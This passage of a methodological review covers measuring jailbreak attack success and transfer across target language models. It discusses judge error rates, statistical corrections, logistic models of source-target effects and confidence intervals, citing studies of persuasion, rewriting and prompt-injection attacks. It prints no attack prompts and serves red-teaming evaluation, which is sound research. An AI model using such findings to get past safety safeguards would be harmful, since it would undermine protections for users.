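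The manual review supports the rubric in this case, but we can't tell which judge is wrong from their disagreement alone. For the fictional scenario, the classifier counted no successes and the rubric counted 56. Nobody labelled those responses independently, so either judge could be mistaken, or the two could be counting different things. The refusal-phrase rule isn't always the most lenient judge. For the persuasion attack on Vicuna, it counted 46 of 50 requests as successes, while the rubric counted all 50.

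The judges also didn't always score the same response. Where an attack produced several responses per request, the refusal-phrase rule counted a success if any of them passed, the classifier scored one response chosen by a separate model, and the rubric judge used the highest score it gave to any response. This may explain some of the differences, but not those for the fictional scenario, which had only one response per request. The rubric judge has another problem with the persuasion attack, because the model it uses, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts. It gave Vicuna's responses an average score of 1, the maximum, and Nguyen and colleagues say nobody has independently checked its accuracy in this setting.

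The choice of judge also affects comparisons between targets. Averaged over the eight attacks, Vicuna is the easiest target and Llama-2 the hardest under all three judges. But the success rate on Vicuna is about twice that on Llama-2 when judged by refusal phrases (87% against 45%) and nearly five times as high when judged by the rubric (47% against 10%). The rewriting attack succeeds at almost the same rate on Qwen3-8B and Vicuna when judged by refusal phrases (100% and 98%), but at very different rates when judged by the rubric (4% and 64%).

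### How errors change the measured rate

Judges make two kinds of error, and two rates describe them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If a is the true success rate, a fraction a of the responses are real successes, and the judge marks TPR of them. The remaining 1 − a are failures, and it marks FPR of those. The expected measured rate is therefore

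measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that equal accuracy isn't enough for a fair comparison. In their example, attacks succeed half of the time on both targets, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each:

| | TPR | FPR | Successes found, of 50 | False successes, of 50 failures | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 38 | 8 | 46% |
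| Target B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 45 | 15 | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes per 100 responses on each target, but more of them are missed successes on A and more are false successes on B. The 14-point difference between the targets comes entirely from the judge's mistakes.

Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely that their judges often mistook for a harmful answer, which rarely happened with other models. In their results, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

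One reason a judge's error rate differs between targets is that models fail to answer in different ways. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested judges on human-labelled responses. A refusal-phrase rule wrongly counted about 6% of plain refusals and all incoherent responses as successes. Suppose 90% of one target's failures are plain refusals and 10% are incoherent, while another target's failures are split evenly between the two. The rule's false positive rate would be about 15% on the first target and 53% on the second. This could easily happen in a transfer study, because a string of odd characters tuned to one model may make another respond incoherently.

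### Targets of unequal safety

Even if a judge has the same error rates on every target, it distorts the comparison between safe and unsafe ones. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05:

| True rate | Real successes found, per 1,000 responses | False successes, per 1,000 responses | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | about 6% |
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 73% |

The true gap is 79 percentage points, but the measured gap is about 67, because judge errors generally multiply the gap by TPR − FPR, here 0.85. The ratio changes much more. The attack works 80 times as often on the unsafe target as on the safe one, but the measured rates differ by a factor of only about 12. The measured transfer ratio from the unsafe model to the safe one would therefore be 0.08, when the true ratio is about 0.01.

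*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports a similar result for general safety grading rather than jailbreaks. In 5,000 decisions about responses, people chose "harmful" 146 times, or 2.9%. The automatic grader missed 76 of these and wrongly added 233, which raised the measured rate of harmful responses to 6.1%. Its FPR was only 4.8%, but harmless cases were so common that most of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

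False successes also add up over repeated tries. If an attack counts as successful when the judge marks any of ten responses as a success, an FPR of 5% could give the safe target in the table a measured success rate above 40% with almost no real successes.

### How accurate judges are on different targets and attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most detailed comparison of judges on the same responses. The researchers attacked four open models with requests from HarmBench, collected human labels for 6,642 responses and compared them with the verdicts of four automatic judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it varied with the combination of attack and target. For requests sent without an attack, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and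 58% of those from Gemma-27B.

These near-chance accuracy figures are probably much lower than they would be on ordinary responses, because people labelled only the responses that a fifth judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Suppose a judge with the error rates above scores 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. It flags 45 of these and about 48 harmless ones. An exact copy of this judge would be right about only 48% of the flagged responses, despite being right about 95% of all 1,000. The four judges aren't copies of the fifth, but they may well make some of the same mistakes.

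The labels are better evidence about the judge that chose the responses. People labeled only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). One of the attacks sampled up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives even a rare error many chances to occur. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

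Taking a vote among several judges may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that judges were sometimes wrong even when they were almost unanimous. When all the other judges misjudged a response, the remaining judge was right at most 30% of the time.

The measured success rate depends on which model acts as judge, as well as on the judge's instructions. Davis and colleagues asked small language models whether a response complied with the request. Qwen 3.5 missed 74% of the responses that substantively complied. Gemma 4 missed only 30%, but it counted 38% of plain refusals as successes. For one attack, the reported success rate was 6% with Qwen as judge and 88% with Gemma. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so some of this 82-point difference may come from different attack prompts.

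In the paper's own method, a language model is given only the response and guesses what request it answers. The method then checks whether that guess matches the original request more closely than it matches several decoys. It almost never mistook a refusal for a success, but it missed many real successes, so a low attack success rate from this judge is weak evidence that a target is safe.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels and found that structured rubrics did best. The best method split each request into smaller criteria, and StrongREJECT also did well. Davis and colleagues got much worse results with StrongREJECT, possibly because they used small models to apply it. Its average error on plain refusals, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 with Gemma and 0.40 with Ministral 3.

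Rewording the judge's instructions can also change how safe a target appears. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) had one judge model score responses from six targets using 12 versions of its instructions. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a gap of 24.2 percentage points, while the average gap for the six targets was 13.4 points. Because rewording affects some targets more than others, using the same wording for every target doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

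A transfer study should publish the judge's error rates for each target model and, if it compares attacks, for each attack. Timm and colleagues do part of this for their leaderboard. They report separate error rates for each model and area of misuse, based on 600 human-labelled responses, but call the breakdown preliminary.

### Correcting the rate

If the error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

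a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two targets of unequal safety, this correction turns 5.85% back into 1% and 73% back into 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it, and epidemiologists have used it since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests. The labelled sample and the attack test can have different shares of successes, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both.

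The correction fails if TPR and FPR are nearly equal, because the judge then barely distinguishes successes from failures. With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.50, an error of one point in the measured rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

The correction also fails if the judge's error rates were measured on responses unlike those being scored. Maple and colleagues report that their judge missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Their eight models had an average unsafe rate of 18.65% under attack, so the corrected rate would be an impossible −42%. As with version 0.5 of the benchmark, the judge must have raised false alarms less often on the models' responses than in the test of its accuracy. The team warns against treating the unsafe rates as precise. Grading each model against a reference model can cancel only the errors that the two have in common.

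Applying a judge's error rates on one target to another target can make a comparison less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with exam answers instead of jailbreaks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts made it look 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction with shared error rates made it look 33 points less accurate. With separate error rates for each model, the same correction gave a difference close to zero, but the uncertainty interval ran from about −64 to +53 points because the judge was poor at marking Gemma's answers.

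Each target therefore needs its own human labels. How many depends on the true rate and on the precision required. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The next table uses a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and assumes that n is very large and that the labels are split between failures and successes in the best way. The last column is for a team that uses no judge and has people label a random sample of responses.

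| True rate | Precision (95% confidence) | Labels to correct the judge | Labels without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ± 1 point | about 2,500 | about 380 |
| 50% | ± 5 points | about 140 | about 380 |
| 80% | ± 5 points | about 170 | about 250 |

Correcting for the judge's errors reduces the number of labels needed when the attack often works on the target. When the target is very safe, the correction wastes labels, because even a small uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate is large compared with a true attack success rate of 1%.

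On a safe target, people's time is better spent reading every response the judge flags. If attacks succeeded in 1% of 1,000 responses, the judge would flag about 60, and a person could pick out the nine or so real successes among them. Checking a random sample of the other 940 would then put an upper bound on how many successes the judge missed.

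## Statistical analysis of source-by-target results

Even with a perfect judge, a cell of a transfer matrix may show a high success rate because the requests are easy, the source produces strong prompts, the target is weak, or the two models share a weakness. A statistical model can be used to estimate the effects of the request, source and target together, and to measure how much of the result for a particular source-target pair those effects leave unexplained.

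### A model with a term for each cause

The usual choice is a logistic model, which works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, a rate of 50% means odds of 1, and a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. If p is the probability that a prompt built on source j for request i succeeds on target k, the model is

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = μ + r_i + s_j + t_k + u_jk

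Here μ is the overall level, r_i is how easy request i is, s_j is the strength of source j's prompts, and t_k is target k's vulnerability. The term u_jk is the effect that source j and target k add in combination, and it is the only term that represents transfer specific to the pair.

Take an invented matrix with two sources and two targets, in which the requests are all equally hard:

| Source | Target X | Target Y |
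|---|---|---|
| P | 80% (odds 4) | 50% (odds 1) |
| Q | 50% (odds 1) | 50% (odds 1) |

With P's prompts, the odds on X are four times the odds on Y. If only general strength and vulnerability mattered, the same would hold for Q's prompts. They have odds of 1 on X, so they should have odds of 0.25 on Y, which is a success rate of 20%. The actual rate is 50%. The size of the discrepancy is

(4 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 4

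where 1 would mean no pair-specific transfer at all. This single number describes the whole table, so it can't show whether Q suits Y unusually well or P suits Y unusually badly. A matrix with J sources and K targets contains (J − 1)(K − 1) such comparisons. With only one source there are none, so adding more targets to a single-source experiment never separates a target's vulnerability from its relatedness to the source.

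Analysts should either give cells in which the source and target are the same model their own term or leave them out. *Guiding not Forcing* reports that prompts its new attack generated on Llama-3 succeeded 85.2% of the time on Llama-3 and 21.0% on Llama-2, while prompts generated on Llama-2 succeeded 77.8% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.2% on Llama-3. The odds ratio comparing success on Llama-3 with success on Llama-2 is nearly 1,400 times as high for the Llama-3 prompts as for the Llama-2 prompts. Much of that difference probably comes from tuning the prompts to their source model, which is not evidence about transfer.

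Large matrices produce too many comparisons. The 21 sources and 13 main targets that Meade and colleagues used allow 240, each based on little data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends multilevel models for AI evaluations structured like this. Such a model assumes that related quantities come from a common distribution, and pulls noisy estimates towards the average. For a transfer matrix, an analyst could assume that all the pair terms u_jk come from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimate its spread. A spread near zero would mean that the pairing of source and target hardly matters. The analyst could also test this by fitting the model with and without the pair terms and checking which version predicts new results better.

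### How much the target explains

Yang and colleagues' experiment provides a small real matrix, with two sources and six targets that both sources share. These are the new attack's success rates, in per cent:

| Target | Prompts from Llama-3 | Prompts from Llama-2 | Difference in points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 10.7 | 15.8 | +5.1 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4 | 13.5 | 16.7 | +3.2 | 1.28 |
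| Yi-1.5 | 58.8 | 67.0 | +8.2 | 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2 | 80.2 | +8.0 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2 | 87.5 | 81.8 | −5.7 | 0.64 |
| Vicuna | 88.2 | 82.3 | −5.9 | 0.62 |

General source and target terms account for about 98% of the variation in the log odds, nearly all of it from the targets. The remaining 2% includes pair-specific transfer and chance. Llama-2's prompts did slightly worse on Vicuna than Llama-3's did, even though Vicuna descends from Llama-2.

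Transfer studies in other fields have found similar results. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same kind of decomposition to translation quality between pairs of languages and finds that general source and target terms explain 93% of the variation for one model and 88% for another. In *Donors and Recipients* (2025), which fine-tunes models on one task or language and tests them on another, the target also explains the largest share of the variation. However, two Llama models attacked with the same method were unlikely to differ much as sources. In the 2026 prompt-injection competition, the source made a very large difference, partly because of how the organisers selected attacks for their collection.

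### Percentage points or odds

As the averages for weaker and stronger targets showed, an attack can gain more percentage points on one target but improve more in relative terms on another. With Llama-3 as the source, Yang and colleagues' new attack and their baseline compare as follows on two targets:

| Target | Baseline | New attack | Points gained | Success rate multiplied by | Failure rate divided by | Odds multiplied by |
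|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 2.2% | 21.0% | 18.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 24.0% | 58.8% | 34.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

Even a comparison in relative terms is ambiguous, because the success rate grew by a larger factor on Llama-2 but the failure rate fell by a larger factor on Yi. The odds ratio combines both changes: it is the factor by which the success rate grew multiplied by the factor by which the failure rate fell.

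Percentage points are the natural scale for an attacker with a list of requests, because they show how many more requests get an answer. Odds are usually better for judging whether an improvement is specific to one target, because they have no upper limit. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so Yi's, which started at 24%, couldn't have grown ninefold whatever the attack did.

The logistic scale is only a convention, and some pair effects appear on one scale but not on another. In the matrix of six targets, Llama-2's prompts beat Llama-3's by 5.1 points on Gemma and 8.0 points on GPT-3.5, which might suggest that they suit GPT-3.5 better. But the odds ratio is almost identical for the two targets, so the effect almost disappears on the logistic scale. A reversal, in which the better source depends on the target, is stronger evidence of a shared weakness because no change of scale can remove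 it. Llama-2's prompts did better than Llama-3's on Gemma but worse on Vicuna, although these differences are small enough that chance could have produced them.

Analysts should also fit the model to individual results rather than to cell averages, because averaging shrinks the apparent difference between targets, and shrinks it more when requests vary more in difficulty. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10% of the time on one target and 50% on another, and the other half succeed 50% and 90% of the time. Each request's odds of success are nine times higher on the second target, but the odds calculated from the overall rates of 30% and 70% differ by a factor of only 5.4.

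Attack prompts seem to vary a lot in how often they succeed. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a logistic model of jailbreak success with terms for the target, attack strategy and topic, among others. After allowing for these, a prompt one standard deviation above average had nearly seven times the average odds of success. The corresponding figure for differences between participants was about two. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) includes a term for each of its 18 human raters, which keeps a strict rater from making a model look safer than it is.

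A single vulnerability term per target may be too simple. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a model from educational testing that resembles the logistic model above without the source terms. It gives each request a difficulty and each language model a level of safety. They fitted it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated safety across benchmarks, while three explained 77%. If targets are weak on different kinds of request, and sources happen to produce good prompts for different kinds, the resulting differences in success rates will look like pair-specific transfer. Adding a term for each combination of target and request category would help separate these differences from pair-specific transfer.

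They also found that, within every benchmark, requests differ by roughly a factor of ten in how sharply they distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. The four-term model doesn't account for this, because in it a more vulnerable target raises the log odds by the same amount for every request.

### What counts as one observation

The margin of error on a success rate depends on what the rate is supposed to describe. For a rate p on n independently chosen requests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

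√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times this. With 200 requests, a rate of 21% has a margin of about 6 points. This is the right margin for one fixed prompt, and it indicates how far the prompt's rate might move on other requests of the same kind.

But the 21.0% on Llama-2 is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, and most readers will want to know how well the method transfers rather than how well one prompt did. For that question, each newly built prompt is one observation, so there are only three. The margin is

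4.30 × 7.4 / √3 ≈ 18 points

which gives a range from about 3% to 39%. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three runs give such a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Pooling all 600 attempts would give a margin of only about 3 points. Miller warns against pooling several answers to the same question, since they aren't independent, and attempts that share a prompt have the same problem.

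This calculation assumes that each run built a new prompt. Yang and colleagues write only that they repeated each experiment three times, but the assumption is very likely correct. If they had collected new responses to a fixed prompt on the same 200 requests, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most about 3.5 points, but the baseline's standard deviation on Llama-3 was 27.6 points.

The same reasoning changes the comparison between Yi and Llama-2. Based on the spread between runs, and allowing for the two attacks' unequal spreads, the 95% interval for the gain is about 1 to 36 points on Llama-2 and about −15 to +85 points on Yi. Yi's estimated gain is nearly twice as large, but three runs aren't enough to establish that there was a gain. These intervals account only for chance, and Chouldechova and colleagues stress that intervals don't correct for a biased judge or badly chosen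 requests.

Replayed attacks raise a similar question. In the 2026 competition, 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 went into the replay. If half of them work on some other model, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%, provided that the attacks are independent. They probably aren't, because they come from at most 17 scenarios, and attacks in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

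design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. With 13 scenarios, there would be about 3.4 attacks in each. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.2, the 44 attacks would be worth about 20, and the interval would widen to between 30% and 70%.

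*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on maths problems, where variants of one template form a group. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula, 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

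Attacks can share an author as well as a scenario. Besides the family of 63 similar attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found three smaller clusters that each came from a single person. Yet they publish very narrow intervals for the competition's success rates. The rate for agents using tools, for example, is 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That width corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts, but the attempts came from at most 464 people and 18 tool-use scenarios. The interval is reasonable as a description of these attempts, though the uncertainty for other scenarios or attackers must be much larger.

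### Comparing results on the same requests

When two targets receive the same requests, comparing them request by request usually gives a more precise answer than comparing the two totals. Suppose a prompt succeeds on 60 of 200 requests on target X and 40 on target Y, with this overlap:

| | Success on Y | Failure on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success on X | 35 | 25 |
| Failure on X | 5 | 135 |

The two rates differ by 10 points, with a margin of error of 8.4 points if we treat them as coming from separate sets of requests. A paired analysis reduces the margin to 5.2 points by calculating the difference for each request (1, 0 or −1) and using the spread of those differences. Only the 30 requests with different outcomes favour either target. Outcomes matched on the other 170, which shows that largely the same requests are easy on both targets. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free".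 Like the conditional transfer rate, a paired analysis requires the result for each request.

The method also works for the pair-specific part of transfer. For each request, the researcher takes the difference in success rate between X and Y with prompts from source P, subtracts the same difference with prompts from source Q, and averages the results over the requests. An average of zero means no pair-specific transfer on the percentage-point scale. With only one prompt per source, a clear result may reflect the prompts rather than the models, so the researcher again needs several prompts from each source.

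### Resampling requests and model families

For more complicated statistics, such as the transfer ratio, there may be no simple confidence interval formula that fits the design, and the bootstrap is a common substitute. A computer draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. Each draw of a request must include all of that request's results, for every source, target and repeated try, because the bootstrap would otherwise treat related results as independent.

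Resampling requests shows how much the result might change with other requests on the same models, but not how much it might change with other models. Each of the 20 models that Angell and colleagues studied appears in 38 of the 380 ordered pairs, so one unusual model can affect a tenth of the data. A permutation test partly addresses this problem by shuffling the models' names in the similarity matrix, which moves each model's row and column together, and checking how often the shuffled matrix correlates with transfer as strongly as the real one.

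Shuffling names doesn't account for similarities between models from the same family, and the 20 models belong to just three families. Resampling whole families is meant to account for these similarities, but three families give only ten different combinations, three of which contain a single family. Qiu tested this kind of resampling on a coding benchmark whose tasks come from different software projects. Intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 82% of the time with four projects, 53% with two, and never with one.

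No calculation can make up for having so few families, but a researcher can repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time and report whether the finding holds. Qiu estimates the variation between groups from earlier results on the same benchmark. A transfer study could do the same if other teams had published matrices covering more families. Without such data, the conclusion applies only to the families tested.

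### Rates near 0% and 100%

Many transfer rates are close to zero, where the usual formulas for standard errors and confidence intervals fail. If an attack never works on 200 requests, these formulas give a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the attack can never work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that such intervals are also too narrow in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also performed poorly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. For no successes in 200 requests, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%.

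Growth in odds is an unstable measure when the baseline success rate is near zero. The baseline's rate on Gemma was 0.3% ± 0.3 over three runs of 200 requests, which is consistent with two successes in 600 attempts. The new attack reached 10.7%, so the odds grew about 36-fold. They would have grown 72-fold if the baseline had succeeded once and 24-fold if it had succeeded three times, but the gain would have stayed between 10 and 11 percentage points. A study that ranked targets by growth in odds would put Gemma well ahead of Llama-2 because of one or two responses.

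The log odds for a cell with no successes are minus infinity, so a logistic model can produce an enormous pair effect from it. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), for example, compared relevant images with random noise as attacks. Its logistic model gave a large contrast for Claude, but only because noise had never worked on Claude, so the paper treats the contrast as descriptive. For such a cell in a transfer matrix, it would be better to report the count and an upper limit than an estimate of u_jk.

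Assumptions that rule out extreme values can stabilise the estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their statistical model separately to two halves of their language models. The 25 HarmBench requests that seemed to separate language models most sharply in one half kept only 38% of that sharpness in the other, compared with 76% after they added such assumptions. But the estimate for an empty cell then comes largely from the assumptions.

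A request that every model refuses, or every model answers, contains no information about differences between models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such requests before fitting. When estimating log odds, the information in one result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so a result is about 13 times as informative at a success rate of 50% as at 2%. A team that wants to detect pair-specific transfer should therefore choose requests and targets on which attacks succeed fairly often but not always. It would need a separate, unselected set to estimate how often attacks transfer in general.
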